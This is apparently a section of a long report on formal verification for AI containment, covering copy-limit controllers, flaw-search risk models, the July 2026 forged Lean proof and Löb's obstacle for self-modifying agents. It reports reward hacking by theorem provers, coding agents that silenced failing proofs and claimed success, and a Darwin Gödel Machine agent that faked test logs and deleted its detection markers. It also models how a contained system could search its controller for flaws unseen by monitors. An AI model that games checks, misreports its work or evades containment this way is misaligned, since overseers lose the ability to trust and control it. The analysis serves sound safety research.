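Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His main example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out internal bugs in its software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate from about 50 percent to about 60 percent.

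Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Specialists call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it allows for everything that can happen, along with some things that can't. A controller using one would refuse some harmless actions, as a strict monitor does.

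The difficulty is showing that the model allows for everything. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that it has no certified limit on its error. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, which Dickson would not dispute, but it does not show that anyone can prove a model sound.

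Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. In a related design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the situation over the next step or two. A guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to monitor the model, so Zac Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he says that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper but does not accept its main claims. For containment, the backup may take over too late, because it cannot recall a copy that has already escaped.

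### The DNA example

The two sides disagreed most sharply about machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argued that proving such a machine harmless would require simulating a virus's effects on a whole human body over several years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likened the requirements of such proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

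Ammann replied that a conservative test could be much simpler. It would check only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if so. She admits that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she bases on it is beyond current technology.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote proposals that Dickson criticised, gave a different answer, saying that they had never intended a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. This is a much better answer, because it replaces an impossible prediction with a comparison against a list, which is a rule that software can enforce. But the rule no longer specifies harm, so the board has to judge which sequences are safe, and a mistake by the board is a specification error that no proof about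 the machine will reveal.

Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular device, along with tamper-resistant hardware. She accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware, so these measures reduce what must be trusted but don't eliminate it.

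### What the programme now aims for

Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people will do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite such closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary. The complaint is fair about containment, because a self-improving system that is only allowed to propose schedules for a power grid could fall within the plan's scope, but the same system working as a general assistant would not.

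*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a revised plan by the programme's director, reports that ARIA has since moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The agency made the change because AI had progressed faster than it expected and an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now puts cybersecurity first but still plans to model physical systems.

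This brings the two sides closer together, because Dickson had always accepted that verification can remove bugs from code, and in cybersecurity the thing to be verified is usually a program. The revised plan also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so it funds ways for people to examine both. People can examine a rule like "at most fifty copies", which fits on one line, but nobody has yet written a specification of "harmless" for them to examine.

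## What changes when the controlled system adapts to the controller?

"At most fifty copies" is a rule that software can enforce, but a controller with a fault in it enforces the rule only until some request triggers the fault. How soon that happens depends on who is sending the requests. Software engineers call the pattern of requests the *operational profile*, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over the inputs a program receives in actual use. For software that acts on demand, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability of failure as a sum over every possible request x:

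P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next request is x. F(x) is 1 if the software fails on x and 0 if it handles x correctly. The code determines F, but the sender of the requests determines P.

The address filter that compared only the first twenty characters fails when an unlisted address shares those characters with a listed one. If one request in a million is for such an address in ordinary use, the filter fails once in a million requests. But if the program it restricts starts requesting only such addresses, the filter fails every time, even though its code hasn't changed. Zhao accepts that adaptive attackers choose their inputs in response to the defences, so tests on sampled inputs may not predict how often they succeed, and a security claim also needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

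Adaptation also changes which faults matter. Adams found faults in IBM's software that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Such faults hardly affect ordinary users, but a system that looks for flaws can trigger one as soon as it finds it.

In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) hoped to measure security as engineers measure reliability, by how well a system can be expected to resist breaches under stated conditions, including attack. This would be the right measure for a controller. But someone has to state those conditions, and they may no longer hold a month later if the controlled system has improved itself and attacks differently.

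### Drift, training and search

Requests can drift towards a flaw in the controller by accident. A system that retrains itself may start to phrase its requests differently, or its users may give it new work. Zhao reports that the AI model GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. The same model would get about 87 percent right if nine in ten questions came from the easier set, but about 59 percent if nine in ten came from the harder set.

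Drift is as likely to move away from a flaw as towards it, so statistical testing still works if operators repeat it after each change, but the tests are slow. By the earlier arithmetic, 1,000 processor cores would need 17 days to support a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹ per request. If the system retrains every night, operators need 17,000 cores to finish one test before the next change.

Training can also push a system towards exploiting a flaw even if the system isn't searching for one. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 happens to pass by exploiting a flaw in a check, and that each round of training doubles the odds of attempts that pass this way. The odds start at 1 to 999. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, so about half of all attempts exploit the flaw. The operators would see only a rising success rate, because the faulty check records each exploit as a pass.

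Small models already exploit flaws in this way. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean. The model writes each proof one short step at a time and learns from the proofs that succeed. The program connecting it to Lean did not run Lean's full checker on every step, and on a set of 244 problems that program accepted 12 incorrect proofs from the model. Lean rejects the published example when it checks the whole proof, so Kripner and Straka now recheck every finished proof that way.

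*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found the same problem in at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a much better-known system. A bug in older versions of Lean had let one command report success without an ordinary check. The paper concludes that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises the reward. Three proofs are too few to support such a broad claim, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone designing a check.

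Philipp's coding agents, which silenced failing proofs and reported success, are harder to classify. The agents were not being trained at the time, and the study does not show whether they meant to deceive. Philipp attributes the behaviour to agents working towards passing whatever check they have, and weakening the check if that is easier than improving the code. After the agent switched to excluding code from proof, Philipp could not have a program reject all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. The ban therefore depends on written instructions and human review. A controller whose rules need exceptions has the same weakness, because violations are easiest to hide among the exceptions.

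Deliberate search goes further. The system reads the controller's code or studies its responses, guesses where the mistakes are, and tries them.

### How long a search takes

A simple model shows what deliberate search does to the risk. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured its quantities for a real controller. Suppose the controller has k flaws, any one of which would let the system out, and the system finds each of them at an average rate of r per hour of search. The chance of missing one particular flaw for E hours is e^(−rE), and the chance of missing all of them is e^(−krE). The chance of a breach is therefore

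1 − e^(−krE)

With three flaws that take 10,000 hours each to find on average, r is 10⁻⁴. A search of 2,000 hours has about a 45 percent chance of success, and one of 24,000 hours has over 99.9 percent. The longer search would take one copy 2.7 years, a thousand copies sharing the work a day, and 1.05 million copies 82 seconds. A more capable system has a higher r. Only the product of r and E matters, so a tenfold increase in r has the same effect as searching ten times as long.

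The designers won't know k. The earlier estimate was that a 1,000-line filter, at the best defect density on record, has a 2.4 percent chance of containing a dangerous coding error. The last column of the table shows the results of the same search on that filter.

| Hours of search | Breach, if there are three flaws | Breach, if there is a 2.4% chance of any flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45% | 0.4% |
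| 10,000 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 24,000 | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | practically certain | 2.4% |

The last column levels off at 2.4 percent. Once the search is long enough, the rarity of failures from a flaw no longer affects the risk, which equals the chance that a reachable flaw exists. For a controller of this kind, the quantity to estimate is therefore the probability that it has no faults, because a low failure rate is poor evidence of low risk.

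The model's weakest assumption is that r is constant. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the usual statistical guarantees hold for test programs that choose inputs without using earlier results, but not for programs that use each result to choose the next input, because their chance of finding a flaw should rise as they go. *STADS* (2018) is a little more encouraging. In its main example, an estimate of how much of a program remained unexplored became inaccurate under this kind of guided search, then recovered over about twelve hours as new discoveries slowed. But that search tool was fairly simple. A self-improving system might stop finding anything for a month and then improve enough to start again.

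The model also lets the search run for as long as the system likes. *The worst truism in information security* objects to the saying that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must be perfect, because finding and fixing bugs is only part of a security team's job. Another part is noticing an attack. Suppose that monitoring detects the search at an average rate of δ per hour, and that the operators then shut the system down for good. The chance that the breach comes first is

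kr / (kr + δ)

With the same three flaws and detection after 100 hours on average, the chance that the system finds a flaw before it is detected is 0.0003 / 0.0103, or about 3 percent, however long the system would otherwise have run. That is far below near-certainty, but it holds only if the search is visible. A system that has a copy of the controller's code can search the copy in its own working memory and send nothing suspicious until it finds a flaw.

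### The forged proof of July 2026

A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as its checker, which may have a *soundness bug*, a flaw that lets it accept a proof of something false. On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

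The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's checker. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. The Lean team says it pushed a fix one hour later, in an account that skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes. Lean's release notes (2026) also date the corrected version to 28 July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists every earlier version as affected.

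Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. By 10 August, Lean's release notes listed five such bugs, two of which affected Lean's recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "this is going to keep happening" (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

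Lean shares this problem with other proof assistants. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many of them, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, and does not rule out more.

This gives little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith, because someone had to build the bad proof around the bug, and an honest proof is unlikely to hit it by chance. Anyone worried can run an old proof through the corrected checker, as Brossard advises. The danger is greater when whoever writes the proof benefits from a false result. If a controlled system, or an AI much like it, supplies the proof that its own controller is correct, operators should treat the proof as an attack on the checker.

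### Why a second checker helps less than it seems

In June, seven weeks before the forgery, the Lean project had listed four separately maintained checkers and invited people to submit more, reasoning that disagreements between checkers expose bugs that no single checker would catch. The forgery passed two of the four. Their bugs were unrelated, but the proof was built so that nanoda wrongly accepted the part that Lean failed to inspect.

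The nanoda bug was already public. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean report, so the forgery passed only an out-of-date copy. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean because that part of its design was copied from Lean, which makes this an ordinary common-cause failure.

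Brossard takes the incident as proof that rechecking with an independent program was not enough. The Lean team replies that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, because the forgery needed two different bugs. Both statements are true, but it is easy to give the team's too much weight.

Adding a second proof checker can help much less against a system that searches for flaws than against accidental errors. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one ordinary proof in a million, and their mistakes are independent. Both will accept the same bad proof once in a trillion, so the second checker makes accidental failure a million times rarer. Now suppose a system needs 10,000 hours on average to find a usable flaw in each checker. It can study one and then the other, and find both flaws in about 20,000 hours. If a single proof can exploit both flaws, the second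 checker only doubles the search time.

The same correction applies to the earlier limit of 10⁻⁵ for a complex controller backed by a simple filter, because that limit assumed that the forbidden action was chosen at random. A system that has learned which actions the complex controller misses will choose one of those every time, so the limit rises to 1 percent, the chance that the filter has a dangerous fault. The second barrier is still worth having because it takes time to defeat, and failed attempts may reveal what the system is doing.

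### Proofs that cover every action

The best reply is that a proof over every possible action does not weaken as the system becomes more capable. Containment verification and the seL4 proofs both cover anything the system might do, so a cleverer system has no options outside the proof. In the search model, the proved code adds nothing to k, and with zero flaws the risk stays zero after any number of hours.

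The system then targets whatever the proof assumes, and shortcuts in the proof can add assumptions. Lean, for example, has an option that speeds up some proofs by running compiled code, which means trusting the compiler as well as the proof checker. While trying out a method of AI code review, the security company Trail of Bits found that one text-handling function behaved differently in compiled code than in its mathematical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this mismatch to give a very short but worthless proof of the theorem. Lean's proof checker was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included the extra trust in the compiler, so a reviewer who read the list would have been warned. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that automatic evaluations forbid the option or restrict it carefully.

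Every proof about software assumes that the hardware works correctly, and here it matters whether the controlled system can cause a hardware fault. In an exchange between Makarius and Paulson, two developers of Isabelle, Paulson mentions mathematicians who distrust even a checker of a few hundred lines because of "cosmic rays and the like", and calls this view extreme. It probably is extreme for a theorem, since anyone can rerun the check on another computer, but a controller can't rerun its check if a stray particle changes a stored "no" to a "yes" at the wrong moment.

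Ordinary statistics still work for faults of this kind, because particles strike at random. If radiation disabled each controller once in 10¹² hours, 1.05 million of them running for a year would have about a 1 percent chance of a single such failure, and making the controlled system more intelligent would not raise that chance. Duplicate processors that compare answers would lower it greatly, since particles strike them independently.

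A program can deliberately cause errors in some memory chips by accessing them in an extreme pattern, so this flaw belongs in k along with the software flaws. Duplicate processors help less against it, because a pattern that works on one chip may well work on an identical one.

### Can defenders search first?

Defenders can run the same search for flaws before the system does, and fix what they find. *who watches the watchers*, an essay by the tester who attacked lean-zip, argues that the cost of discovering security bugs "is collapsing". Easier search helps both sides, and the doubling of recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 shows that there were many to find. Which side gains more depends on how many flaws there are.

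In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. Defenders who test for ten million hours will find about 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that they will miss the one the attacker found.

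The three-flaw controller gives the opposite result. If the defenders search for 100,000 hours, each flaw has an e⁻¹⁰ chance of remaining, and the chance that at least one remains is about 1 in 7,000. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod call current efforts to keep computer systems secure a "Red Queen's race" that nobody can win. That seems right for the huge, fault-filled software they have in mind, but it does not follow for a program with only a few faults.

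This assumes that both sides search equally well. If the controlled system can find a kind of attack that the defenders' tools cannot, r is zero for the defenders and positive for the system, and the defenders' 100,000 hours do not help against that attack. This becomes more likely over time if the system is self-improving.

Patches also take time, which matters if the system keeps running meanwhile. Suppose there is one flaw, the defenders have 9,000 copies of a search program looking for it, the controlled system has 1,000, and every copy has an r of 10⁻⁴. The defenders have a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw first, but they succeed only if the system also fails to find it before the patch is in place. If patching takes one hour, their chance of success is 81 percent. If it takes ten hours, it is 33 percent, and if it takes five days, they have practically no chance.

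Real patches cover this whole range. The fix for the July bug came an hour after the report, but the forgery had already been public for three days, and users still had to install the new version. In the case Trail of Bits reported, the Lean team fixed one part in about three hours and the rest in five days. Quick repairs can also create new problems. A stricter check added to the Lean interface that Kripner and Straka used rejected valid proofs that split into separate cases, so they had to design a different check for their own tools.

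Operators of a contained system have an advantage over people defending the internet because they decide when the attacker runs. They can finish their own search for flaws before they switch the system on, and pause it whenever somebody reports one, so it doesn't run while a reported flaw is unpatched. They lose the use of the system during the repair, and the approach works only if the first to find the flaw is on their side. Kumar published the forgery, so people could study it, but a system that had found a way out would have no reason to reveal it.

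### How much there is to search

A small controller should give the system few flaws to exploit. Lean is an awkward example for this argument, because its designers kept the proof checker small so that people could trust it, and people still found several soundness bugs in under three weeks. But a proof checker has to accept an enormous variety of inputs, including new definitions that build on one another in complicated ways, and the July bug was in the handling of one such feature. Even short code can have exploitable flaws if it has to accept almost any input.

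The controller that counts copies can be far simpler. Suppose it accepts only one-byte messages, which have 256 possible values, and stores only the number of free places, from 0 to 50. There are then 51 × 256 = 13,056 combinations of stored number and message. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on one core. At that rate, a computer could test all the combinations in 41 seconds, which would leave no untested case for any search to find.

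Very few useful controllers are as simple as this counter. Even a list of permitted addresses allows far too many possible requests to test them all, so a proof is necessary. The 13,056 tests also cover only the counter, not the operating system that delivers the messages or the processor underneath. A system that finds nothing to exploit in the counter can use its remaining time to look for flaws in those.

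## Can a guarantee survive when the system modifies itself?

A proof about the copy counter stops applying when somebody changes the counter, so whether a guarantee survives self-modification depends on which program changes. The controlled system may rewrite itself while its controller stays the same. Operators may have to update the controller as they give the system new work. The system may also write the next controller or its own successor.

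### What engineers have to prove again

If the controller is fixed and the proof covers every possible action, the proof still holds no matter how often the system retrains. But the operators have to recheck the trusted base if a new version of the system comes with new hardware or needs access to another service.

Updating the controller takes more work. Suppose the operators of the fifty-copy controller want copies to move between machines. A move starts a copy on the new machine before it stops the old one, so if fifty copies are already running, there are briefly fifty-one. Somebody has to decide whether the limit allows this, and an engineer then has to prove that the new program meets the new specification.

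The switch between controllers needs a proof too. The old proof assumed that the controller starts with no copies running and fifty free places. If the new controller also starts with fifty free places while thirty copies are running, it will allow eighty in all. It must start from the old controller's count, and the old controller must not start any copies after reporting that count, because they would go uncounted. Losing a message that a copy has stopped would only make the new controller allow too few copies.

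If the system writes the new controller, engineers need the same proofs, but they can no longer assume that the author is honest. A system that writes its own successor is even harder to cover, because the successor may write further successors, and the proof has to cover those programs before they exist.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a proof searcher and a problem-solving method, which can be quite poor. It also has axioms, statements it takes as true, about its hardware, its starting code, its environment and how to score success. One axiom might be that the processor moves to the next instruction unless a certain bit makes it jump to another.

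The searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove that making one now would give a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. If the code is left alone, the machine keeps searching, so the comparison already includes better rewrites it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls the chosen rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

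The guarantee is about the score, which may have nothing to do with containment. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher, so the machine could drop the requirement for proof if it proved that this would raise its score. If the score ignores the limit on copies, the machine could also prove that breaking the limit would raise its score. The proofs also depend on axioms about the hardware and environment, which are part of the trusted base.

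### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a deeper problem. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, a consistent proof system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A is true" only if it can already prove A.

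This is surprising, because people who use a proof system normally believe that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the system cannot prove this about itself in general. To see why, suppose that it can prove "if A is provable, then A".

1. A standard method of self-reference gives a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then A".
2. If L is provable, then so is the fact that L is provable, and A follows from the two together. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then A is provable".
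3. Combining this with the supposition gives "if L is provable, then A". That is L, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can now prove that L is provable, and A follows.

Suppose a system acts only after proving, in a proof system T, that the action stays within the limit. Its goal is to build a faster successor that obeys the same rule and also uses T.

1. Building the successor is an action, so the parent must first prove that everything the successor does will stay within the limit.
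2. The parent cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because it cannot foresee them all. It knows only that the successor will find a proof in T before each one.
3. The parent therefore needs the principle "if T proves that an action stays within the limit, then it does".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a given action only if T can already prove that the action stays within the limit. The parent is back to checking actions one by one.

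The parent can approve a successor whose proof system is suitably weaker than its own. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each generation then needs a weaker proof system than the one before.

That may be tolerable for containment. Designers could start with an ordinary proof system, add axioms stating that its proofs are true, and repeat this a hundred times. A machine starting with the strongest of these systems could approve a hundred generations of successors, enough for nightly rewrites for over three months. Operators might even welcome an automatic end to self-modification. The later machines would be weaker only in what they could prove from their axioms, so they could still be faster and more capable.

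### Ways round the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine cannot conclude that the statement is true, even if it knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does. But the machine can obtain the proof and check every line.

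The machine's designers could instead let it act whenever it knows that a proof exists. Weaver showed that this solves the simple case but not some others. For each number, the machine can prove that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, and it can prove that it could do this for every number. It still cannot prove the general statement that no number encodes such a proof, because that would establish its own consistency.

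Weaver responded by adding the notion of an "assertible" statement, which is roughly one that has a perfect justification. The enlarged proof system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. The designers can let the machine act on assertible statements, but they make that decision outside the proof.

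Other researchers have changed different parts of the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) replaces the usual rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves. *Working through a small tiling result* has a program prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly, and warns that the method is brittle. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to systems that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such systems would trust their successors, but Demski sketches some results of that kind for systems that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

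A realistic system can only estimate the probabilities of its successor's choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* calculates that an error in this estimate carries over directly into the final guarantee. The error must therefore shrink towards zero as the system learns, but nothing ensures that it will.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses Löb's theorem as one of several arguments for a much stronger conclusion, that full containment is impossible. Haider defines complete control as both predicting everything an AI will do and making it obey safety requirements, but the fifty-copy controller enforces its limit without predicting anything. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from proving that all its own proofs are sound, but engineers can still use that system to prove facts about a controller.

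Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably, and extends the analysis to systems that modify themselves. Like the earlier theorem about halting and harm, the argument does not rule out a checker that rejects all unsafe versions and some safe ones, because such a checker is not complete.

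### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The self-improving systems that people have built use tests instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave up on proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) because nobody can work out in advance the details that determine whether a change helps an AI agent. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

The system starts with one programming agent, a language model with Python code that gives it tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. The agent reads the records of its test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

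After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 percent.

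The Polyglot result also shows a weakness of selecting agents by test score. The best agent scored 38 percent on the small set of tasks that guided the search, seven points higher than on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of many scores favours agents that were lucky on those tasks. An operator who accepted new versions because they passed a fixed safety test would face the same problem.

The agents sometimes invented evidence. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that didn't run its tests but wrote a fake log showing that they had all passed. The agent later relied on the log as if it were real.

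Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code added markers to the record. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the agent passed the check because there were no markers left to copy, just as a rule about recorded tools holds when the record is empty.

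Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so the method produced some real progress. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the functions were visible. They caught this case of cheating because the archive keeps every change. The underlying mistake was to put part of the check in code that the agent could edit.

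Much of the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change. The language model stayed the same, the agents could not alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive, and everything ran in a sandbox with time limits. In containment terms, this was a changing system under a fixed controller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future designs might also include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

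Newer systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the 2026 system Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience as they improve. If an agent changes during a task, nobody has a chance to test the new version before it acts, so the controller has to be ready for any version.

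### Medical devices, aircraft and brakes

Regulators have dealt with changing software for years, mostly by controlling when and how it changes. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application. A company whose software detects tumours in X-rays might get permission in advance to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds a stated share of the tumours in a test set. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

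A plan that specifies how a system's code may change would be hard to apply to a self-improving system, because nobody can list its future changes. The plan would instead have to specify what the system may do, which would make it a controller's specification.

Aviation regulators prefer software that does not learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes *learned* AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Europe's regulator, EASA, limited its 2024 machine-learning guidance to models trained beforehand. Assessors can examine a frozen model like any other version of a program, as long as new versions arrive more slowly than they can examine them.

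*Run-time assurance* allows faster change. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex program normally runs the machine while a monitor watches the machine's state. If the machine nears a state from which a simple, well-understood program could not recover it, the monitor hands control to that program.

A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, and the complex program can accelerate the car by at most 3 metres per second every second. Before the next check, the car could travel about 2 metres and speed up to 20.3 metres per second, which raises its stopping distance to 41.2 metres. The monitor must brake if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away.

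This calculation holds whatever the complex program does, even if it rewrites itself between checks. It depends on a limit to how much can change in a tenth of a second, which the engine and brakes set.

| Practice | What can change | What it assumes about change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Only what the plan describes | Foreseen and bounded |
| Frozen models in aviation | Nothing in flight, with a new assessment for each version | Slow |
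| Simplex architecture | The complex program, in any way | Bounded effects between checks, with recovery still possible |

A Simplex monitor could keep temperatures safe in a factory run by self-modifying software. It is less suited to preventing escape, because no backup program can recall a copy that has already got out.

### Can AI-written proofs keep up?

A small, fixed proof checker could allow controllers to change much more often. An AI submits a new version with a proof that the version meets the specification. Another fixed program installs the version only after the checker verifies the proof. George Necula described a similar idea in 1997 under the name *proof-carrying code*.

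A guarantee can survive self-modification despite Löb's theorem, because the AI does not have to prove that its own proof system is reliable. Each new version needs only a proof about that version, as with the assistant whose work Weaver's machine checks line by line. People decide whether to trust the checker. The guarantee can then carry over to any number of new versions, as long as the checker and the specification stay the same. If the AI proposed replacing the checker with one that accepts more proofs, people would have to judge the new one themselves.

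Schmidhuber's machine must prove that a change makes it better. Zhang and colleagues gave up on such proofs, and containment does not need them either. It requires only that the agent's effects stay within the limit. Engineers could therefore use tests to decide which agents to keep and proofs to make sure that the controller still contains all of them.

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme is funding tools for this kind of work. Ammann describes a database that would accept some changes only with a proof and would check only what each change affects. The installer would also have to load exactly the program the checker approved.

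The time needed to repair proofs is unlikely to be the main problem for a small controller. AI agents typically repaired and rechecked the whole xv6 proof in about two hours, and a controller of a few hundred lines should take much less time. If a new proof isn't ready, the old controller can keep running while the system waits for its new permissions, unless the update was meant to close a dangerous gap in the rules.

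Changes to the specification are harder to speed up, because people have to review the new rules. Suppose one update in 50 changes the specification, and a careful review takes one person two days. At ten updates a day, one reviewer can keep up. At a thousand a day, reviewing the 20 new specifications would take 40 people. AI could help them find mistakes, but if the system proposing the changes also helps review them, its approval isn't independent. Operators who want the guarantee to last would have to limit how often the rules change, even if the system itself improves every hour.
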